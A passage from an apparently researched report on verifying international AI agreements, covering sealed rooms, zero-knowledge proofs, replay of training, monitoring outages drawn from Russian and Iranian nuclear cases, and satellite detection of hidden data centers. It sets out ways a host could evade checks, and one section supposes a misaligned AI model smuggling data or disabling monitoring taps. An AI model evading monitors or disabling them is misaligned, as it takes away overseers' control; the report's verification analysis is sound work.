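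In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose a single neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together, and whose computations neither side can see. Each side's ordinary data centers would produce commitments, using either the security features of current AI chips or network devices like the taps described earlier. The host would later send the corresponding data, encrypted, to the neutral center. Programs there would confirm that the data match the commitments, then test the data against the rules. The parties could use both methods of making commitments at once, so that a cheater would have to break two unrelated systems.

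Their approach to proving what is in a building comes from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would visit often while the equipment was being installed, then return for repairs, at random and when the monitor asked. Cameras, accelerometers and similar sensors would watch for tampering without detecting what the chips were computing. The designs could be public, with prizes for anyone who found a flaw. For armies and intelligence agencies, the Oxford group suggests looking into data centers built in shipping containers, which could move to undisclosed places after inspection.

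The group says a realistic plan for the neutral center is still needed. It also points out that the location affects what happens if a state leaves the agreement. If the center were in Virginia, a crisis would leave the encrypted weights of China's best models in American hands. Matching centers in both countries would make the risk more equal but wouldn't remove it. Anyone who copies the encrypted data in transit can also keep it until someone breaks the cipher. The weights may have little value by then, but customers' messages could still be sensitive.

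If the site were in a third country, neither rival would control the building. The test-ban treaty's data center in Vienna works well this way, partly because every member may see its data. But an AI center would hold data that almost nobody may see, and each side would worry that the other had recruited someone on the staff. For checks on inference, a room in each data center looks like the better choice, since three racks are easy to fit in and the model weights never have to leave.

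The trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, described earlier, tested on a small scale the kind of software that such rooms need. It showed that each party could keep its data hidden from the others, which matters because the monitor has secrets too. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that has seen the questions can train a model to pass the test.

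Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use this approach at scale today, though not for state secrets. Running the same code on separate machines from each side, as in the sealed room, would avoid relying on chip makers' security features, but the trial didn't test this.

### What warhead inspectors tried first

In arms control, an *information barrier* is a system that takes in secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer. Arms controllers needed one because the radiation from a nuclear warhead identifies it but also reveals its design. The draft cites two American systems as precedents. CIVET analyses radiation readings with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspector only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware built for one task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum in an isolated environment.

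A second approach avoids recording the secret at all. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a way to compare warheads using a *zero-knowledge proof*. Taranto (2016) explains the procedure in *Nuclear Science*. A beam of neutrons passes through a reference warhead and the warhead under test, and detectors behind each count the neutrons that come out. Before the test, the host secretly loads every detector with the "negative" of a real warhead's pattern.

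Suppose a real warhead would add 4,000 counts to a detector, and both sides have agreed on a total of 5,000. The host loads 1,000 counts beforehand. If the warhead is real, the inspector sees about 5,000 and learns nothing about the design, because that total was known in advance. A fake that adds only 3,000 counts would leave the total at 4,000. The host could load 2,000 counts to bring it back to 5,000, but the inspector decides at random which detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the one being tested. If the rigged detector ends up behind the reference, it shows 6,000. The cheating goes undetected half the time in one round, and about once in a thousand times over ten rounds.

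The group tested the idea on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories says its weakness is that the monitor can't examine the loaded detectors, because they contain the secret, and so has little reason to trust them. *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (R&D World, 2017) describes Marleau's alternative, CONFIDANTE. It places two objects on opposite sides of a single detector, with a patterned cylinder turning around the detector. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other. If the objects are identical, one half lets through from the second object whatever the other half blocks from the first, so the count stays steady. The monitor can operate the machine and see all its data, because a match produces only noise.

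Marleau's team tested the method at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide, and the count stayed steady. When the two objects differed, their signals did not cancel out. A slight misalignment could reveal an object's outline, so the team suggested reducing the readings to a single number that nobody could work backwards from. The team planned a smaller version that would detect gamma rays, and hoped for a trial at Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads.

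All these methods need a "golden" warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An approved list of AI models needs a trusted reference too, because matching hashes prove only that the data center is running the file that the testers examined. Comparing files is much easier than comparing warheads, though.

Governments haven't adopted any of this for counting warheads under a treaty. American, Russian and international experts worked on information barriers for surplus weapons material from 1996 to 2002, but never used them. Glaser told Taranto that past negotiations had dealt with missiles, bombers and submarines but not the warheads themselves, partly because checking them might expose secrets. The New START inspectors carried neutron detectors, but for the simpler job of confirming that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Marleau argued that the tools have to be ready before negotiations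 begin, because negotiations leave little time for research. Sealed rooms in data centers also have to be ready by then, and nobody has tested them against a serious attacker.

### Proofs instead of a sealed room

A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. The host would send the monitor a file proving that weights matching a given commitment produced a given answer, and the weights would never reach the monitor's machines. These proofs used to be very slow to produce. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites a system from 2021 that needed more than eight minutes to prove results for 20 images.

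By 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on one AI chip. The draft uses this as its baseline. A hundred chips, or 0.05 percent of the 200,000-chip fleet, could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the monitor could be 95 percent sure that less than 0.028 percent of the requests were forbidden. If zkLLM's proving time kept growing with model size as it did in tests, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips to make as many proofs.

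Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 92.5 seconds to prove what a model with 32 billion weights did with 4,096 tokens. Per weight and per token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though still 41 to 50 times slower than running the model. Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, works on a Meta model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. *Maverick* (2026), a rival way for customers to check a provider, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second when it proves many prompts together, or about nine seconds for a prompt of that length.

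| System | What one proof covers | Time on one AI chip | Time for 3,200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens; 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | 30 days |
| FlashProve | One token after a 1,024-token prompt; 400.7 billion weights | 58.8 seconds, or about 9 in large batches | 2.2 days, or about 8 hours in large batches |
| Solberg's Sable | 4,096 tokens; 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | 3.4 days |

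These figures are for different chips, but by any of them, a few dozen chips or fewer could handle a day's sample for models of these sizes. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The bigger concerns are what the proofs cover and what they reveal.

Sable covers a whole answer, including the random choice of each token and the point where the answer stops. That would close the channel described earlier, in which a host hides data in the wording of answers. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. At 3,200 proofs a day, a host would reveal all its weights in about six days, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

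FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only whether one token was the model's most likely choice. An optional mode checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. Neither mode checks the random choices that most services use, and a shortened answer passes as a complete one. A host could therefore still hide data in the wording of its answers.

Both systems also require the host to serve a whole-number version of its model, because the proofs work on whole numbers while AI chips calculate with rounded fractions. With Sable, the converted 32-billion-weight model's most likely next token matched the original's in 86 percent of cases, and the converted model predicted text somewhat less well. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Companies that compete on quality may refuse even these losses. *FlashProve-Next*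 (Song, 2026) describes ongoing work on proofs for ordinary services that leave the model unchanged. The demonstrations so far are small. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time, and part of the argument that the proof reveals no secrets is still missing.

Another way to save work is to prove only some of a model's layers, the successive stages that each token passes through. The host commits to the whole computation, then must prove layers chosen at random. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this to models of up to 70 billion weights, though it tested the largest only once. A cheating host could compute an approved model's layers honestly and falsify just one to get the answer it wanted. If a model has 80 layers and the host has to prove eight, each check has only a 10 percent chance of catching this. The monitor would need ten times as many checks to compensate,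 which would use up most of the saving.

Even a perfect proof shows only which model produced an answer. To prove that the answer was allowed, the host would have to run the screening program inside the proof, which would require knowing how the program works. A monitor that wanted to keep its tests secret would therefore still need a sealed room. Most proof systems also reveal the model's basic layout, including the number of layers, even when they hide the weights. Proofs could replace replay for checking which model ran, leaving the sealed room for the much smaller number of records that need reading.

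### Replaying training

A reader of the draft accepted exact replay for inference but maintained the objection for training. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the reader argued that there is no way to recheck a sample with little computation. Cankaya had earlier told another reader that it probably made sense to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. The objecting reader thought those audits would give the most ambiguous results of all.

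The saved copies of the weights described earlier partly answer the objection, because the clusters can start from one copy and replay only as far as the next. But replaying a training step takes far more computation than replaying an answer. Each step for Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 6.2 seconds on 16,384 chips, or 28 chip-hours. A sealed room with 128 chips would need 13 minutes to replay one step. If the host saved a copy every 500 steps, replaying the stretch between two copies would take the room about four and a half days. The 54-day run would have about 1,500 such stretches, and the room could replay about 80 a year.

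Random sampling also catches cheating less reliably in training than in inference. A host that lies about inference has to do so often to benefit much. In training, it could falsify a single stretch by swapping in weights from a secret run, then continue honestly from there. Checking 80 random stretches out of 1,500 would catch this about 5 percent of the time. The monitor could improve its odds by choosing the stretches in which the weights changed most, since a swap would probably cause an unusually large change.

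*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives an auditor who can repeat the whole run a faster way to find a false step. The auditor and the host each hash their weights as they train. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of 750,000 steps, 20 comparisons are enough to find the first false step. But repeating the run takes as much computation as the original training, and the auditor has to hold the host's data and code.

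Proofs for training are at an earlier stage than proofs for inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs for 512-token challenges in 16 to 131 seconds, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. The host also has to commit to the weights, which takes roughly two minutes per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. In inference, the host can reuse one commitment until the next update, but training changes the weights at every step, so the host would need a new commitment for each step the monitor picks.

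For the next few years, a rule about training will probably have to rely on counting chip-hours, limiting bandwidth and auditing the finished model. Testers could do the audit in the same sealed room used to replay answers. They could measure what the model can do, but they couldn't tell what data the host had trained it on, or be sure of finding behaviour that appears only on a secret cue.

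## When data stop, alarms sound or results disagree

A host can stop any of these checks by switching off the equipment. The monitor would notice at once that the data had stopped but would not know why. The cause could be a blown fuse, a broken cable, sabotage by a third country, or a training run that the host wanted to hide. Nuclear monitors have had to interpret similar interruptions in Russia and Iran.

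### The Russian stations that went quiet

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Kremlin's spokesman later appeared to confirm it.

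Russia hosts seven of the test-ban network's radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles from the air. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that stations began to go silent two days after the blast, and that by August 13 only two of the seven were still sending data to Vienna. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) identifies the silent stations as Dubna and Kirov in European Russia, Zalesovo in the Altai region, and Peledui and Bilibino further east. It also reports that Russia's Defense Ministry runs the stations, so the operator had an interest in keeping the test secret.

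An expert can tell from the mix of isotopes in the air what kind of device released them. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, suggests that Russia may have wanted to keep foreigners from working out the engine's design, or to avoid alarm and embarrassment at home.

Russian officials first blamed "communication and network issues". On August 20 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was voluntary and that the test-ban organisation had no mandate over weapons development. Two stations were transmitting again by then. An Associated Press report on the Stimson Center's site, *Michael Krepon cited in article about concerns raised by Russian data*, says that they were also backfilling the missing data. Lassina Zerbo, the organisation's head, had been among the first to link the outage to the explosion, but he now praised Russia's "excellent cooperation".

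According to Pollack's summary, Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at Middlebury, found it "extraordinarily unlikely" that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiation accident. The network's communications were down about 3.4 percent of the time in 2025. If each of the seven stations failed independently at that rate, the chance of finding five of them down at any given moment would be roughly one in a million.

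This rules out five separate faults, but not a single fault in a shared link, which "network issues" could mean. Russia probably withheld the data on purpose, though nobody has proved it. A shared fault is hard to believe because the stations stopped on different days, and Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury pointed out that they were the ones most likely to detect the plume. Bilibino fits less well, since it is about 4,700 kilometres from the blast. An official with a real network fault to report also has little reason to argue that sending data is voluntary.

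The outage concealed little. Russia's own weather service named four isotopes it had detected in Severodvinsk, the nearest city, and these confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission. Lewis told reporters that the international network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data, according to The Fiji Times. A data center monitor would have no neighbouring stations to supply the missing data.

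Anne Pellegrino, another Middlebury expert, thought the Russian stations had probably kept recording while withholding their results. In Iran, inspectors agreed to a similar arrangement in advance.

### Recordings under seal in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to watch places that its ordinary inspections don't cover, including workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments in February 2021. Iran and the agency then agreed that the agency's cameras would keep running and that the recordings would stay under seal in Iran until the parties restored the deal, when the agency would receive them. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports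 that agency staff could still service the equipment every three months.

In June 2021 saboteurs damaged the workshop at Karaj. Iran blamed Israel, removed the four cameras and did not let inspectors examine them until September, more than ten weeks later. One camera's memory unit was missing. Masterson (2022) recounts in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* that Iran insisted the sabotage had destroyed the records and suggested that a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called that idea absurd. The workshop restarted in August, but new cameras did not arrive until December, so the agency could not tell whether Iran had made parts in between.

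Iran ended the arrangement in June 2022 and had the agency's equipment removed, including 27 cameras. Grossi said that if the cameras returned within three to four weeks, inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored recordings, but that a longer gap would require much stricter inspections. Monitoring was not restored in time. In a later report with the same title (2025), the agency said it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

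A short gap in monitoring can undermine a long record because anything made during the gap can remain in use afterward. A centrifuge built during a week without cameras can enrich uranium for years, and a model trained during an unrecorded week can be used for just as long.

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors had already lost sight of the centrifuge workshops, but they had still kept track of the uranium and had visited the enrichment plant at Fordow on June 10. Now they lost sight of the uranium stockpile too, which they estimated included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

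IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board adopted a new resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the first bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

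Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the halt in inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the agency sees no technical reason to stay away. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The dates support part of each claim. Iran began restricting inspectors long before the 2025 bombing of its enrichment plants, but the bombing ended the checks on its uranium.

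### What storage with the host can do

Sealed storage gave the Iranian talks more time. For 16 months Iran could withhold its recordings without destroying them, so a restored deal could have started from a nearly complete record. But the seals could not force Iran to hand over the recordings or prevent cameras from being bombed or removed.

The AI designs also leave the full records with the host, but the monitor holds a hash of each one. If the Karaj camera had sent a hash to Vienna every minute, the agency would have known which minutes were missing and Iran could not have substituted other footage, although inspectors still would not have seen the workshop.

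A host that can't produce a challenged record may claim that fire or sabotage destroyed it, as Iran did. Keeping a second copy in another city, under a separate seal, would make that excuse much weaker. It would also protect an honest host if an enemy bombed one building to make the host look guilty.

### How many faults are normal

In a data center, the parties can at least measure how often hardware fails. The rate given earlier, one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, means about 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips. If failures are independent, the daily count should usually stay within about ten of that average, and an honest site would exceed 125 on only one or two days in a thousand.

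A host could fake another 19 failures a day and stay below the daily limit of 125 on about five days in six. Over a month, though, it would report about 3,450 failures instead of 2,880, a difference that chance would almost never produce. An equally strict monthly limit would let the host fake only about five failures a day. If each fake let it take a server with eight chips off the record for a day, it would have the use of about 43 chips. At the rate used earlier, those chips would need almost two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

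The baseline in that calculation is doubtful because it comes from one training run on one type of chip, published in 2024. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate because Cankaya and colleagues found no data for inference. Real failures also tend to happen together. A broken cooling pump can stop a thousand chips at once, so an honest site would have more bad days than the formula predicts.

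The parties would therefore have to measure normal failure rates before the agreement started. A host could run its machines hot during the trial to make failures look common. A monitor could demand a limit equal to the rate at its own best-run site and then accuse everyone else of cheating. Applying one limit to both countries would discourage both tricks. When the host reports a broken chip, guards could also lock it in an unpowered room, so the host would lose the use of any chip whose failure it faked.

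The monitor's own devices will fail too. Suppose a site has 1,000 taps, each covering 200 chips, and each tap breaks once in five years and takes a day to replace. A tap will then fail about every two days without any tampering. If every link had two taps, both taps on the same link would be down together only once in four or five years across the whole site, so a double failure would be much more suspicious. As with the Russian stations, this reasoning fails if a single cause can disable both taps, so each tap needs its own power supply and cable.

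### How long a silence is too long

A break in sending hashes matters much less than a break in recording, because hashes that arrive late still fit the chain. During a break in recording, the chips behind the tap could be doing anything.

The amount of unseen work depends on the number of chips and the length of the gap, so chip-hours are a fairer measure than hours. At the rate used earlier, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, and 10²⁶ take about 70 million. The table applies this to a 200,000-chip site that stops recording completely, under a cap of 10²⁶ operations. The responses in the table are one schedule the parties might agree on.

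| Time with nothing recorded | Operations the site could perform unseen | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 × 10²³ | The host explains over the hotline |
| 1 day | 7 × 10²⁴ | Inspectors replace the failed equipment |
| 3 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | The host limits traffic between groups of chips, which allows inference but not large training runs |
| 2 weeks | 10²⁶ | The monitor may treat the silence as a breach, whatever caused it |

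Under a cap of 10²⁴, the site could break the rule in less than four hours. Even ordinary faults would be a problem, because the 1,000 taps in the example above would leave about 960,000 chip-hours a year unrecorded, more than a run of that size needs. A strict cap therefore requires double taps, but a few broken devices hardly matter under a loose one.

Deadlines are easy to check, but a host could repeatedly stop sending data for just under the limit. The rule should therefore cap total unrecorded chip-hours over several months. It should count only gaps in recording, not in transmission, because a monitor could cut the host's cable or jam its satellite link to use up the host's allowance.

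**Backfilling**, or sending missing records later, lets an honest host clear itself after a cable is cut. But a host can check its own records before deciding whether to return them, and a guilty one may destroy them and claim an accident. If the penalty for losing records is smaller than the penalty for cheating, cheats will choose to lose them. One answer is to count the missing time as time the chips spent on forbidden work. An honest host would then lose part of its allowance, while a cheat could gain no more than the allowance already permits. A monitor could also refuse to accept genuine late data, so the hosts' own copies of the hashes need to count as evidence.

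**Automatic inspection** after a device fails would avoid bargaining like that over Karaj, where inspectors waited ten weeks to see the cameras and about six months to replace them. A host could still stage a convincing fault before inspectors arrived or refuse them entry, though a refusal would be easier to interpret than missing data. The monitor could abuse the rule by building taps that fail on command, which would give its inspectors a reason to enter whenever they liked. To limit this, inspectors should see only the failed device, both sides should help dismantle it, and a monitor whose devices fail unusually often should be allowed fewer visits.

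**Shutdown by default** is the strongest rule, because the chips would stop unless they regularly received proof that the monitoring worked. A host would gain nothing by withholding data, but it would still have a motive to bypass the mechanism, or to connect hospitals and banks to the site and then demand exemptions. The bigger danger is that the monitor could abuse the rule, closing a rival's data center by making its own tap fail. A third country could do the same by cutting a cable. Beijing has objected to the possibility of remote shutdown in the H20 chip, so it is very unlikely to accept this rule. The traffic limit in the table is milder, since a false alarm would stop training but not service to customers.

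In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the sensors watching for hidden transmitters signal the monitor only when they detect a violation. If the host cut a sensor's cable, the monitor couldn't distinguish this from the absence of a violation. The working draft also raises the question of what alarm route could withstand interference by a state when two processors disagree. Sending a signed "all clear" on a fixed schedule would solve part of the problem, because blocking the message would raise the alarm.

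### Telling a fault from an attempt to cheat

When a check fails, inspectors still have to work out why. The working draft points out that cheating, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, and a mistake in the screening software can all produce a mismatch. A host that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less to fear, but the agreement will soon collapse if the monitor treats every bug as a violation. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

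| What the monitor sees | Innocent cause | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes arrive late | Broken cable or carrier fault | Whether the late hashes fit the chain |
| A tap stops recording | Worn-out part or power cut | The second tap, and dismantling the first |
| The host can't produce a record | Failed disk or fire | The copy in another city |
| A replay gives a different answer | Wrong batch size or software version in the log | Replays with other plausible settings |
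| A program flags a text as forbidden | The program misjudged it | A different program, or a human reader |

Under the draft, the parties would test the system for common false alarms, then agree on steps that reveal more and more until the investigation establishes error or malice. The draft does not specify the steps. Some investigations will never establish either. Nobody outside Iran knows what happened to the Karaj memory unit, and Swedish investigators could not determine whether the *Yi Peng 3* had dragged its anchor on purpose. An agreement therefore needs a rule for unsolved cases. Counting them against the host's allowance would let the parties move on without an accusation.

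Revealing more at each step also gives the monitor a reason to want alarms, because it could see more of the host's customers' data by making its screening program oversensitive. The parties could require both sides to approve the program, but the monitor would then have to show the host what it was looking for.

### Hiding among false alarms

Readers of the draft doubted that screening programs could deter anyone. One expected so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the monitor to ignore them. Another argued that a host could cheat without evading the samples, by keeping the alarms it caused within the normal rate while the monitor learned to dismiss them. On this view, no investigation procedure can make up for a poor detector, because the error rate limits what anyone can conclude from an alarm.

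The earlier example partly supports them. A program with an error rate of one in a thousand gives an honest host about three alarms a day. A host that cheated on one request in a thousand would double that, and the monitor would notice within about a week. A host that cheated on one request in 10,000 would add only a tenth. To be confident of that difference, the monitor would have to count alarms for about nine months and know the honest rate to within a few percent. During those months the host could send 1.7 million forbidden messages a day.

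The monitor would have caught one of those messages about every three days, but could not have told it from the false alarms. A second screening program could help. If it also made one error in a thousand, independently of the first, both programs would raise the same false alarm only about once a year. In practice, two programs will often misjudge the same odd text, and a host could deliberately fill its honest traffic with such text. Screening old records again with better software, as the draft suggests, would make that riskier for the host.

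The criticism applies much less to mechanical checks, such as comparing hashes, because the monitor can follow up every failure. The critics have the stronger case for now on rules about what a text is for, such as a ban on influence campaigns. The draft itself lists the accuracy of programs that check such rules, and their resistance to manipulation, among its open problems.

### Opponents that punishment may not deter

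The design assumes a covert adversary, who stops cheating if the expected penalty is high enough. A footnote in the draft acknowledges that someone has to impose that penalty quickly. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, but did not report it to the Security Council until September 9, 2026. The vote to report Iran was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western governments called the delay "patience and prudence" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), and it gave diplomacy a chance. In those 15 months, a 200,000-chip data center could perform 10²⁶ operations about 30 times.

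Another reader of the draft raised a problem that faster punishment wouldn't solve. Both opponents in the draft are groups of people, but the danger might come from a misaligned AI, a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The host could be honest while the model did harm through permitted channels. Its traffic would match the hashes, and a replay would reproduce its answers exactly, because the approved model wrote them. The model might also have no stake in its own future, in which case a high chance of detection wouldn't restrain it.

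That objection is sound as far as deterrence goes, and the draft's threat model does not cover the case. But some parts of the system work without deterrence. Cleaning packet headers at a gateway and capping the traffic between chips both limit what a model can smuggle out, whatever its motives. The host, which decides whether to run the model, can also still be deterred. Stored records would help investigators trace what a model had done and find other copies of it, but only after the event, so the main protection would have to come from testing models before approval and filtering their output.

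A misaligned model might also disable the taps itself, and the host would then know no more than the monitor about the cause. If limits had to wait until investigators identified who or what was responsible, the most dangerous hours would pass without them. Limits that take effect after a fixed number of unrecorded chip-hours would apply equally whether the cause was a model, a government or a broken power supply.

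## Checks that need nothing from the other side

Limits on unrecorded chip-hours apply only to chips that the monitor knows about. Every tap, sensor and sealed room described so far would be in a declared data center. If a host put 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, none of them would detect the chips, because the monitor would have no equipment there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead researchers work at the American policy institute RAND, explains that this gap matters because a host that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Verification is therefore only about as good as its weakest part. Near-perfect monitoring of a declared site in Guizhou achieves little if China can run a second one in secret.

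In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July study from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three problems. Monitors have to stop declared sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that are hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings, then asked which would fail first as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a violation.

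They expect control of declared sites to keep working, because inspectors can cut the power to a suspicious building whatever its size. Control of new chips should also keep working while so few factories can make them. Finding hidden chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to search. Two of the eight proposals include no way to find hidden chips.

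Satellites, espionage and the sales records of foreign chip companies need no permission from the host. Some other methods still depend on the host. Aircraft need access to its airspace, electricity records belong to its utilities, and whistleblower programs and interviews need staff who can speak freely.

### Data centers seen from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment that is hard to conceal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can use images with 50-centimetre resolution to identify the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans. The chips are not visible. The study compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with company announcements and found that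 they did not always match, so the images are a useful check on owners' claims. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

Outside observers can use satellite images to estimate how much of a data center is running. *Huawei Horinger*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, follows a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia through seven high-resolution images. In March 2026, water vapour hung over one building's cooling towers, while another building had no vapour and still had a crane above it, so Epoch counted only the first as running. By May, the second building's fans were turning, which leaves coloured smears in satellite images, and cars were parked outside. By August, three buildings were running, and Epoch estimated that they drew 170 megawatts and held computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia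 H100 chips.

The dates came from the pictures, but the chip estimate also relied on company disclosures and a reported occupancy rate for the area's server racks. A host could publish false figures or none.

Small sites are much harder to spot. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with the chip speed used in earlier sections.

| Chips (H100 or equal) | Power | What stands out from above | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
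|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls, generators and cooling towers | 7 hours | 29 days |

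Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellites can detect draws about 10 megawatts, or enough for 10,000 H100s. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a data centre drawing that much power needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building are suspicious.

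The other evidence for the limit is a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centers. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But the largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where detection starts to fail between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A search of a whole country would also produce false leads. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings.

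The monitor would have more than nine months to find a secret site of 10,000 chips before the site exceeded a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but only three days if the cap were 10²⁴. Satellites therefore help much more with a loose cap than with a strict one. They can't help enforce the draft agreement's registration threshold of 16 H100s, which draw about as much power as a few kitchen ovens.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be hard to conceal. A state could build underground or put the chips inside a factory that already has heavy cooling. RAND's team therefore treats satellite pictures as a supplement, but adds that hiding has its own risks. For example, few companies have built a data center underwater, so a state that hired one would be trusting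 outsiders with the secret.

Satellites that detect heat can also work at night. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company SatVu says its images show details as small as 3.5 metres and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Frequent passes would make it harder to hide a secret site by running it only when no satellite was overhead. They would be less useful for finding chips installed beside a steel furnace, because the furnace's heat could hide theirs.

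### Electricity, network traffic and vibration

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records could therefore reveal a hidden site, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses many in China. Among sites that draw one megawatt, the candidates also include hospitals and cold stores.

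In Guizhou, a state-owned grid company owns the records and could alter them. A state could also avoid the grid by generating power on site.

Spying on network traffic reveals little about training, because the heavy traffic runs between the chips and never leaves the building. Occasional data downloads can go over ordinary connections or arrive on a drive. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling compressors, even underground, but only from nearby. A country could use them to help confirm a suspicion about one building, but not to search a whole province.

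### Counting chips through sales records

A monitor can also start from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Both counts are in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

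The site figure is out of date. It is from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its coverage had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute by September 16, 2026. A later Epoch AI count lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts.

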